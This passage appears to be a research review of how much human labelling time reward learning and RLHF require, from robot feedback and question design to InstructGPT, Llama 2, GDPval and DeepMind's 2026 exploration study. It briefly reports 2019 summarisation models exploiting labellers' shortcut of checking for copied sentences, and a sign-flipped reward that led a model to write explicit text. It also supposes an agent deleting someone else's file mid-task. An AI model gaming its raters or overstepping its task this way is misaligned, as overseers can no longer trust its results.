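Other recent work on real robots uses a different kind of feedback: a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats these interventions as a sign of what the person prefers. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested a related method on five real tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations of each, and cut average training time from 81 minutes to 63. On the hardest task, assembly, it reached 62.5% success in about two hours, while the earlier method reached 10% in slightly more time. Such methods seem to require someone to stay ready to step in, in which case human time is close to the whole training time.

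### From simulated labels to human hours

Tests with a perfect simulated teacher seem to predict fairly well which of two methods needs fewer answers. The pretrained reward model beat PEBBLE both when a program gave the answers and when each of the four people did. But nobody has given PEBBLE the thousands of human answers it would need to match the pretrained method, so the twentyfold reduction in answers has not been measured with people.

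Suppose a new method cuts the number of questions from 1,000 to 100 with a perfect teacher. At four seconds each, the original 1,000 would take a person 67 minutes. If the new questions are close calls that take ten seconds each, and people skip a third of them, the system must ask 150 to get 100 answers. That would take 25 minutes, so the new method would reduce the person's time by a factor of less than three, rather than ten.

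Mistakes also matter more when there are few useful answers, as in Montezuma's Revenge. At an error rate of 10%, a set of 1,000 labels will almost always have close to 100 wrong ones, while a set of ten will have one on average but three or more about 7% of the time.

The discount should therefore depend on how a method saves questions. Exploration and relabelling don't make the questions harder to answer, so any savings they show in simulation should carry over to people reasonably well. Savings from picking the most uncertain pairs deserve much less trust, because people are most likely to skip those pairs or get them wrong. When the saving comes from earlier tasks or recordings, the human hours may just have moved to an earlier stage, and whether the method saves time overall depends on how many new tasks can share those hours.

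## Designing questions people can answer faster

Halving the number of questions saves people time only if each answer takes less than twice as long. Suppose one method needs 1,000 easy comparisons at four seconds each, or 67 minutes of answering. Another gets twice as much information from each answer and needs only 500, but its comparisons are between closely matched options and take 12 seconds each, or 100 minutes in total.

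### How much slower close calls are

Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with a drift-diffusion model, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies to learning from comparisons. Evidence builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the better option, and the person answers when the total reaches a or −a. A cautious person has a large a. If u is the difference in reward between the options, then:

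P(person picks the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au), or a² if u = 0

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with the rewards multiplied by 2a. Under the second line, a toss-up takes the longest, about twice as long as a choice the person would make the same way 98% of the time.

By the same formulas, the answer to a toss-up carries about 13 times as much Fisher information about u as the answer to the 98% question, so it provides about six times as much per second despite taking twice as long. The researchers fitted the model to real people's choices and response times in three datasets, then gave simulated learners a fixed amount of human time to find a person's favourite option. But on all three datasets, a learner that targeted close calls made more errors than one that ignored closeness. The researchers say this is because close calls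 take longer and the learner doesn't know in advance which questions are close. The formulas suggest that the second reason matters more.

The researchers also used response times to estimate how strong a preference is. If someone picks the same option 99 times out of 100, the choices alone hardly show the strength of the preference, but it is probably stronger if the answers take one second instead of three. In the model, u/a equals the average choice (counting one option as 1 and the other as −1) divided by the average decision time. Learners that used response times as well as choices made fewer errors on all three datasets, and a computer can record the times without any extra human effort. However, if a labeller is interrupted, by a phone call for example, the longer response time will make their preference look weaker than it is.

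Later work builds on this idea. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a training method in which small errors in the response-time model do not bias the learned reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model that adapts from examples cannot always infer a new person's reward from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

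### Questions a person can answer with confidence

Suppose a robot is learning how fast someone would like it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range, but the person could not tell the two apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used this example to criticise volume removal, a popular rule for choosing the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. They proved that no question scores higher under this rule than one with two identical options.

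Bıyık, Dorsa Sadigh and the other researchers instead chose questions by information gain, the measure that Zhou and Biyik prefer. Its two terms separate the robot's uncertainty from the person's:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

Here w is a candidate reward function and H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty about the answer, averaged over the candidate reward functions. The best questions are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer. PEBBLE's usual rule, which favours predicted preferences near 50%, uses only the first term.

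In the speed example, suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the person's preferred speed, and the robot considers every speed equally likely. "4.9 or 5.1?" and "2 or 8?" both test whether the preferred speed is below or above 5, so the first term is 1 bit for each. But people would choose the better of 4.9 and 5.1 only about 55% of the time, so the second term is 0.993 bits and the gain is 0.007 bits. For 2 and 8, the second term averages 0.24 bits, so the gain is 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much.

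Information gain takes account of whether people can answer, but not of how long they take. For that, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost:

score = information gain − c(question)

The robot stops asking when even the best question scores below zero. This is provably the right time to stop, because no later question can be expected to provide more information than the best one available now.

If questions are penalised for the time they take to answer, the designer has to decide how many bits to subtract per second. Suppose the easy questions in the opening example provide 0.4 bits in four seconds and the hard ones 0.8 bits in 12. With a penalty of 0.02 bits per second, the hard question scores higher (0.56 against 0.32), even though it provides less information per second. With a penalty of 0.06, the easy question scores higher (0.16 against 0.08). Dividing the information by the time would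 favour the easy question without the designer having to choose a penalty, and seems a better rule when the aim is to minimise human hours. Bıyık and colleagues did not test either rule with answering times. The penalty in their main experiment favoured pairs that differ mostly in one feature, on the theory that people find them easier to interpret.

Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in a random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. However, people compared information gain only with volume removal. In simulation, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers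 than random questions did.

Information gain can waste questions on uncertainty that makes no difference to behaviour, as Park and Collins also suspected. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) instead choose the question whose answer would bring the remaining candidate rewards closest to agreement on something the designer cares about, such as how to rank behaviours in the setting where the robot will work. The questions can then come from an easier setting to judge. They point out that most people find it easier to compare the writing in two paragraphs than in two scientific articles. Their method did up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that transferred to a new setting.

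Asking people about easy cases could save a lot of time in complex domains, but only where the easy cases involve the same qualities as the hard ones. For example, a system can learn to prefer clear prose from comparisons of paragraphs, but it can't learn from them whether an article's experiment was sound.

### Telling people what to look for

A comparison may also be slow because the person doesn't know what to look at. Two clips of a robot arm carrying coffee can differ in the tilt of the cup, its height, and its distance from a laptop and a bystander. Merker and colleagues at MIT developed a method that tells people which feature the robot is uncertain about.

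The robot first uses demonstrations to estimate how much each feature matters. The method then discards the estimates for neglected features and sets the estimates close to zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so choosing pairs by information gain automatically produces pairs that differ in those features. Before the questions, the person gets an explanation of which feature to focus on.

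In simulation, the corrected estimates alone improved the reward of the robot's chosen behaviour by up to 30.8% over standard information gain, across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain came after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a sharp utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The average gain was 13% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. These percentages measure reward after a fixed number of questions, not savings in human time.

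The user study crossed the corrected estimates with the explanations, giving four versions of the coffee task. Each of the 12 participants answered 20 questions in every version. The neglected feature was the distance to the laptop in half of the questions and the distance to the bystander in the other half. The conditions were somewhat idealised, because a program supplied the demonstrations and the researchers specified which feature the system had neglected.

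Both changes significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). They were about equally useful alone, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also reduced the workload that participants reported from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, while the corrected estimates left it unchanged. The study did not measure answering times, so the lower workload is only indirect evidence that people answered faster.

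Explanations can also remove useful information. If a person considers only the distance to the laptop, their answer doesn't show how to weigh that distance against the tilt of the cup. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined because the robot was learning about that feature without learning how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and the participants as a group had no significant preference among the four versions. The researchers suggest having the person consider more features as the robot learns, but they have not yet tested when to do this.

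### Ranking groups of states

*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets people judge many states of a robot at once. The system displays 2,000 states from the robot's recent behaviour as dots on a map, with similar states close together. When the user hovers over a dot, a picture of the robot in that state appears. The user draws loops around groups of states that look about equally good and ranks the groups from worst to best.

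The system turns this ranking into comparisons between individual states. Four groups of 50 states form six pairs of groups, and each pair produces 50 × 50 = 2,500 comparisons, for a total of 15,000. Most are near-repeats, so together they provide far less information than 15,000 separate answers would.

In simulated tests with the same amount of human time, cluster ranking did much better than comparing two single states at a time at holding an arm close to a fixed point (Reacher) and getting a two-legged robot to stand on its head (HalfCheetah). At curling a swimming robot into a horseshoe (Swimmer), both methods reached about the best possible score. Each comparison of two states was assumed to take three seconds.

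With more time, single comparisons came close to catching up with cluster ranking. On Reacher, they took 56 minutes to reach their best result, and cluster ranking matched it in 22 minutes, about 2.5 times as fast. On HalfCheetah, cluster ranking was seven times as fast, taking 30 minutes to match what single comparisons reached in 3.5 hours.

Almost all of these answers came from a simulated teacher. People answered only in three runs each on Reacher and Swimmer, and in a few rounds where one person timed their own rankings to calibrate the simulation. Zhang and colleagues did not run a study with a group of users.

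The test favoured single comparisons in one respect, because their simulated answers were always correct, while the cluster rankings contained errors. But three seconds was the lower end of the time people took to compare video clips in 2017, and comparing two still pictures probably takes less. At 1.5 seconds per answer, cluster ranking would be only 1.3 times as fast on Reacher and 3.5 times as fast on HalfCheetah. The 2017 robots also learned much less per answer from single frames than from clips, so the usual method might have been harder to beat with clips.

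### When the map is hard to read

Cluster ranking saves time only if neighbouring states on the map are about equally good. The map arranges states partly by appearance and partly by what the reward model has learned, so it is least helpful early on, when the model has learned almost nothing. On Reacher, Zhang and colleagues found the groups much easier to label in later rounds. One bad state in a good group can also create 50 wrong labels at once if the person ranks that group above another with 50 states.

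The map is also limited because a single picture can't show a movement such as a backflip. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) therefore used video clips. They also replaced the map with a tree that divides behaviours into smaller and smaller groups. In ten test cases, groups from the tree had more uniform true rewards than groups from the kind of map that Zhang and colleagues used. The user clicks on a branch to select a group, removes any clips that don't belong, and compares it with another group. The system then makes only enough labels to include every clip at least once, because policies often got stuck when it used every possible pair. For example, two groups of eight clips produce eight labels instead of 64.

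Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work trained Hopper to move forward, spending 21 minutes with the group tool and 21 minutes with ordinary comparisons. They produced 86.7% more labels with the group tool, and 10.8% of those labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary comparisons. Policies trained with the group tool earned 61% more reward on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

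One judgement about two groups produces several overlapping labels, so 86.7% more labels does not mean 86.7% more information. Kompatscher and colleagues also ran simulations in which every method received the same number of labels. Group comparisons chosen by an algorithm led to worse policies than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user with access to each group's true average reward did slightly better than pairs, but the difference was not significant.

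Participants found the group tool more mentally demanding, and the sessions began with half an hour of training on both tools. The training took longer than the 21-minute job itself, though that would matter less to someone who labels every day. The researchers recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours at a time and doubt that their design would scale to language models.

Other forms of group feedback may work less well in practice than in simulation. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, and scoring or comparing clusters generally gave the best results. A program can score a cluster by averaging its true rewards, but when Zhang and colleagues asked people for such scores, people found them difficult to give, which is one reason the team settled on rankings.

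Written work is a harder case because readers cannot judge a report at a glance. A map of reports would probably group them by subject, with good and bad ones side by side. Culotta and Bilgic's *Anytime Active Learning* considers another way to save reading time, asking for a label before the person has finished a document, for example after 25 words, but the person may not be able to answer yet. Twenty-five words are often enough to identify a document's topic, but a grader checking a spreadsheet for errors, as in GDPval, may have to check all of it.

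## What human labels cost when training language models

When OpenAI moved reward learning from games to text in 2019, labellers had to spend time reading. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts. Labellers chose the best of four texts at a time, so reading the original passage once let them judge four candidates instead of two.

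For style, 5,000 choices were enough, about as many as Christiano and colleagues had collected for an Atari game, and 20,000 worked no better. The researchers collected up to 60,000 choices for each kind of summary, but the extra labels did not steadily improve the results. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices beat one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases but beat one trained on 30,000 in only 40%, so luck in training probably mattered a good deal.

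These counts also leave out some of the work. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labellers, mixed in test questions with known answers and discarded the labels of people who did badly. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that in a short training run, this extra work could easily outweigh the labels they used.

### Collecting labels while the model trains

The 2019 system could collect labels online, as the Atari system had. It retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labellers, and paused the policy's training whenever answers fell behind. With 60,000 labels each, labellers preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. Online collection made no difference on the style tasks.

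The researchers nevertheless decided to give it up. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training would break the whole run, and they could not easily test one part without the others. Quality control also suffered, because by the time Scale AI identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's answers.

During one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The labellers kept rating its output because they had no way to stop the run.

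Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches. People judge the current policy's texts, the reward model trains on all the labels so far, the policy trains against that fixed reward model, and the cycle repeats. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues switched to this arrangement the next year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Batches made the engineering and label checking easier but did not reduce the number of labels.

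### From thousands of labels to more than a million

The 2020 project took "thousands of labeler hours" to collect 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took at least 111 seconds on average, about 30 times as long as a comparison of Atari clips. Labellers first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, then read the post and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

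Training the larger policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours. At assumed rates of $15 an hour for a labeller and $2 an hour for a GPU, the labels would have cost at least $30,000, compared with about $15,000 for this training run. The comparison covers only the feedback stage, and leaves out failed runs and the training of the original language model.

More labels improved the reward model only slowly. Each doubling of the data raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and the last doubling, from about 32,000 comparisons to 65,000, took at least 1,000 hours of labelling. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by 1.8 points and required no extra labelling.

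OpenAI next applied the method to a general assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. To speed up collection, they had each contractor rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairs of responses and a ranking of nine contains 36, so their 33,000 prompts produced between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

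The contractors provided less information than the number of pairs suggests. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what its 36 pairs could carry if each were an independent yes-or-no answer. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Ranking still saves time because the contractor reads the prompt and each response only once.

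Ouyang and colleagues report that collecting the data and running all the fine-tuning cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent to train GPT-3. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (days of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second), or 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. The human labor may well have cost more than the reinforcement learning and still have been a small part of the total. It was also good value, since contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

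Meta's effort a year later was much larger. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's account of its chat models, describes 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches averaging about 100,000. Labellers wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked how much better the winner was. If each comparison took two minutes, the total would be 47,000 hours, or 24 working years, which is equivalent to 84 people working full time for 14 weeks. The work may have taken longer, because the conversations averaged nearly four turns.

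Labels go out of date as the policy changes, so Meta gathered new comparisons on the latest model before each round of training. Even at this scale, more labels were still improving the reward models at the end.

| Study | What people judged | Judgements | How often two labellers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four continuations | 5,000 per style task | 38% for cheerfulness (25% by chance) |
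| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four summaries | Up to 60,000 per task | 46% for Reddit posts (25% by chance) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | 64,832 | 72% (50% by chance) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Order of four to nine responses | 33,000 prompts | 73% (50% by chance) |
| *Llama 2* | Better of two chat responses | 1,418,091 | Higher for clearly different responses |

### Are people still the larger cost?

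The 2017 estimate put the cost of labour slightly above the cost of computing for one Atari game. For recent language models, the most direct comparison is in an undated essay by Zhu and Kang, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the total computing cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The labelling total was about 3.1 times as large.

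The ratio makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The revenue covers the companies' work for every customer, while the computing figure covers only the final runs of a few models, not the earlier experiments or the cost of building data centres. If the laboratories' experiments cost just over twice as much as the final runs, computing would be the larger expense. However, the final runs include the initial training on text, so the labels would look even more expensive compared with post-training alone (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow).

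Zhu and Kang also calculate that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the labelling increase to Mercor, whose annualized revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. But Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor's growth cannot have multiplied the industry's total by nearly that much. The figure probably comes from averaging the growth rates of companies of very different sizes. A better sign of growth is that Scale AI expected sales of $2 billion in 2025.

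The two case studies assume that each piece of human data costs $100. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples, which would have cost $14 million at that price. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000. Human data would cost more than computing at any price above $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. Those are low prices for expert work, so human data probably did cost more than computing if people wrote the examples. However, MiniMax's examples could have come partly from other models, in which case $14 million would overstate what people were paid.

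Much of this spending also goes to data other than comparisons. The two case studies used problems whose answers a program can check. An expert writes each problem once, and the program can grade any number of attempts by any later model. Unlike a comparison of two responses, a correct answer to a mathematics problem stays useful as the policy changes. A laboratory may therefore spend more on human data while depending less on human feedback.

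Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch, and argue that this should be the most expensive part of building a model. Because their figures estimate what companies should pay for text, they cannot be added to what companies actually pay for labels.

Human labour probably cost more than the final training runs in 2024, but it is unclear whether it cost more than all the computing, and these figures don't show which costs more in 2026. The hours of human work have grown from about five for an Atari game to thousands for summaries and perhaps tens of thousands for Llama 2. Labour's share of the total cost could shrink even as those hours grow, if spending on computing grows faster.

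Elapsed time also depends on the number of rounds, because a company can't collect the next batch of labels until it has trained the model whose outputs will be labelled. If labelling and training each take a week per round, five rounds take ten weeks. Doubling the number of labellers would cut that to seven and a half weeks without saving any human hours.

### When one judgement takes an hour

In the language-model studies above, people mostly judged texts that take a minute or two to read. The best measurements for slower work come from Patwardhan and colleagues, whose GDPval comparisons took over an hour on average. An expert's first grading of a given task took 109 minutes, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. The experts had more experience than the median worker, so $86 is probably too low.

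The table applies these times to 5,000 comparisons. The last column is for 40 people, about the size of the InstructGPT team, each working 40 hours a week, with one label per comparison.

| Time per comparison | Hours, one label each | Hours, three labels each | Elapsed time for 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 5 | 15 | 8 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 833 | 2,500 | 2.6 working days |
| 1 hour | 5,000 | 15,000 | 3.1 weeks |
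| 109 minutes | 9,083 | 27,250 | 5.7 weeks |

At $86 each, 5,000 comparisons would cost $430,000, nearly as much as the computing for MiniMax-M1. Labeling each comparison three times would raise the cost to $1.29 million. Human feedback could therefore cost more than an efficient training run, even with far fewer labels than the hundreds of thousands that chat models have used.

Experts estimated that the work took 404 minutes on average, and grading it took about a quarter as long. In the time it takes to grade four tasks for the first time, an expert could produce one finished example, which contains much more information than four judgments. The case for collecting demonstrations instead of comparisons may therefore be stronger in slow professional work than in tasks where people can judge hundreds of results in the time it takes to produce one.

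Human-written examples only help while people do the work better than the model. In 2023, Meta's researchers checked 180 examples and found that their model's answers were often competitive with human-written ones. They stopped at 27,540 written examples and put more effort into collecting comparisons. By 2025, GDPval's graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of cases, so expert demonstrations had lost much of their advantage on those tasks.

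No one seems to have published measurements of how long people take to judge AI agents' work on tasks of several days. If grading again took a quarter as long as doing the work, a task that takes a person a 40-hour week would take 10 hours to grade, and 5,000 comparisons would take 50,000 hours, or 25 working years. The ratio could be lower where tests can check most of the result, as in some software, and higher where the grader also has to find out what the agent did along the way. For example, two agents can deliver the same file even though one of them deleted someone else's file while working.

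### Why more time does not guarantee a reliable answer

Judgements are often both slow and unreliable when the options are close or each is better in a different way, but reliability does not fall steadily as judgements take longer. Atari labellers answered in seconds and made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs. Reliability was clearly lower for summaries, which took minutes and on which two labellers agreed 72% of the time. GDPval comparisons took over an hour, but agreement was almost the same at 71%, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. *TaP* (2025), a framework for producing preference data, reports human agreement of nearly 80% and cites a usual range of 60% to 75%.

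Agreement varies more within a single task. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, it ranged from about 65% when the least skilled labellers compared two summaries from the same policy to about 85% when the most skilled compared a model's summary with a human one. In one difficult case, seven people split four to three between a summary that conveyed the gist of a post but got a detail wrong and one that was accurate but left out most of the story. The labellers had to decide how much accuracy mattered relative to coverage, so more reading would not have settled the disagreement.

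As a model improves, labellers more often have to compare responses of similar quality, as happened with later versions of the model in *Llama 2*. The paper's reward model for helpfulness predicted the labeller's choice 81% of the time when the labeller had marked one response as significantly better, but only 55% when the difference was negligible. GDPval's graders likewise agreed most often about the weakest models. An hour of labelling therefore tends to provide less information as training goes on, even if the labellers are just as careful.

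Labellers also have a reason to take shortcuts when a proper judgement is slow. The 2019 summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in those of news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying, because copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to spot. This reduced the time per label, but the reward model learned to favour copying instead of good summaries.

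Spending longer on the same question can increase agreement between labelers. When OpenAI's researchers worked alone, they agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but they agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Some of the increase may have come from one person giving way to another, and each discussion took the time of at least two people.

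### What repeated labels buy

The simpler remedy is to ask several people separately and take the majority answer. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeller. Tripling the hours raised agreement by only five points, but the researchers' own mistakes limited how high it could go. Suppose, as for the GDPval graders, that each pair has one right answer and that people err independently. Suppose also that researchers are as accurate as labellers. Agreement of 72% then means that each person is right about 83% of the time, so even perfect labels would agree with the researchers only 83% of the time. A majority of three would agree with them 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%.

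Spending the hours on new pairs is still usually better than spending them on repeat labels. Under the same assumptions, one label carries about 0.35 bits about which response is better. Three labels on three different pairs carry 1.04 bits in total, while three on the same pair carry only 0.69, because the second and third labels often repeat information from the first. A reward model can average out mistakes across similar pairs, so it doesn't need every label to be right. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible, and found that discarding low-confidence labels made the reward model worse.

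Asking several people the same question is more useful for finding out where they disagree. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used one contractor per comparison because of the cost, and acknowledged that this could hide cases where no single model would satisfy everyone. Repeating questions also helps to check whether labellers are doing the job properly, but that does not require repeating every question. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer each of 5% of the questions, which adds 20% to the number of labels. For 5,000 comparisons that take an hour each, this would add 1,000 hours, whereas having three people answer every question would add 10,000.

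## Google DeepMind's 2026 claim of a thousandfold saving

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a language model trained with fewer than 20,000 labels matched one trained on 200,000 labels collected offline. If each comparison takes an expert an hour, a tenfold reduction from 5,000 comparisons saves 4,500 hours. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) also projected that 1 million labels would be as effective as 1 billion. The labels in the experiments came from a simulated teacher rather than from people. This teacher was a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

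The savings reported for earlier methods were much smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists one method that cut the number of labels by 33% to 68% and another that halved it. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in previous work at two to five times.

### Four ways of collecting labels

The experiment compared four algorithms, all starting from the same Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The model had already learned from ordinary text and written examples, but not from comparisons. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, summarising, mathematics and other subjects. Each prompt led to one comparison, and the labels came in batches of 64.

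- Offline RLHF collects every comparison on the starting model's responses, then trains the reward model, then the policy.
- Periodic RLHF works in rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Each round collects comparisons on the latest policy's responses, then retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- Online RLHF adjusts both models after every batch of 64, so the next comparisons already involve the adjusted policy's responses.
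- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with active selection of the responses to compare.

At 20,000 labels, periodic RLHF is still in its first round, so only the two online algorithms can have an advantage over the offline method.

The researchers scored each policy by having it answer 1,000 new prompts and computing the probability that the simulated teacher would prefer each answer to the starting model's. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and 50% means no improvement.

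The online policies also learn from pairs that nobody labels. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, and the reward model picks the best and the worst. The policy trains on that pair as well as on the labelled one, then does the same with another 64 prompts. It therefore generates as many as 32 responses per label, compared with about four offline. But the online policies use a tenth as many labels, so the total is similar, with at most 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels online and about 800,000 for 200,000 labels offline.

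Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, adjusting the policy directly from the choices. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online method.

### The nudge that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Keeping an earlier version of the policy or making it learn more slowly avoided the worst of this but gave up some performance. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small constant, ε, to the signal that tells the policy how much to favour a response. When the system compares response Y with response Z, the signal for Y is:

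P(Y preferred to Z) − 1/2 + ε

The probability comes from the reward model. Suppose it is 70%. Without the nudge, the signal is +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Z, so the policy moves away from the worse response as strongly as it moves towards the better one. With a nudge of ε = 0.05, the signals would be +0.25 and −0.15.

The paper shows that the nudge works but does not explain why. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a likely cause of the collapse. Training can raise a response's probability only to 1, but it can lower the logarithm of that probability without limit. Pushing hard against bad responses can therefore drive the model's parameters to extremes until it produces nonsense, and the nudge weakens that push.

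The nudge also makes the policy imitate the responses it trains on. The full update is the original one plus ε times the update from training on Y as a written example to copy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) makes the same point about an earlier method from Meta that shifts the signal by a constant. This imitation would cancel out on average if the responses were a fair sample of what the current policy writes. They are not quite, because the policy picks each next word or word fragment from only its five most likely options. The nudge therefore probably keeps the policy close to text to which it already assigns high probability.

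In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) interpret a constant shift as pessimism, meaning caution about responses that the data hardly cover. Their proof applies to a policy that learns from a fixed dataset, so it only indirectly supports this explanation for a system that keeps collecting data.

### One hundred predictions for each pair

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. Information-directed exploration uses an ensemble of 100 reward models to predict the outcome of each comparison, then selects for feedback the pair on which the predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues used essentially the same rule for Atari clips, with an ensemble of three networks, and it sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random.

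Training 100 full reward models of this size would take a lot of computation, so Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small pairs of networks to a single shared language model, increasing its parameters by less than 5%. In each pair, one network has random weights that never change and the other trains on the labels, and the prediction uses the sum of their outputs. The fixed networks make the pairs disagree at first. The trained networks can learn to cancel this disagreement where there are labels to learn from, so the remaining disagreement is a guide to what the labels leave uncertain. The policy trains on a separate, single estimate of the reward.

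In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a preference between them would teach the reward model almost nothing about the task. The pair with the most disagreement is "positive" and "Neutral."

The selected pair can also take longer to judge. For another prompt, about why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933, the least informative pair is two nearly identical sentences of about 30 words. In the most informative pair, both responses give the same reason but support it differently, and each is more than 100 words long. A person would have to read several times as much and check the supporting claims. The simulated teacher judges either pair at once, so the experiment counts them equally.

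### Fresh responses or better questions?

The tenfold gain combines the effects of online collection and active selection. The paper plots plain online RLHF only as a curve, without giving figures, so the two effects cannot be separated exactly. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, concludes that online and periodic RLHF both help but fall short of the full method. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing the pairs. The extra networks alone are unlikely to explain it, since a more elaborate reward model did not improve the other algorithms.

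An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers kept the language model fixed. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, trained only a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 responses from a small model, Gemini Nano. A simulated teacher based on Gemini Pro answered the comparisons. The researchers tested four ways of choosing which two responses to compare:

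| Method | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Passive | Takes two responses from the language model at random |
| Boltzmann | Favours responses with a high estimated reward |
| Infomax | Takes the pair on which an ensemble's predictions vary most |
| Double Thompson sampling | Picks two ensemble members at random and takes each one's favourite response |

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many labels to reach the level that passive choice reached with 30,000. Selection also provided some of the benefit of online collection, so the tenfold gain can't be credited to selection alone. The finished system always gave the best-scoring of 100 responses. Passive choice mostly gathered labels on ordinary responses, while double Thompson sampling gathered them on responses that might be the best, which the system would later have to distinguish between.

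Infomax, the rule that the 2026 paper adopts, did well at first in the 2024 experiments but then fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspected that it kept selecting responses already known to be poor. The 2026 study does not compare the two rules, but infomax may work better there because the policy keeps improving, so fewer of its 16 responses are too poor to be worth asking about.

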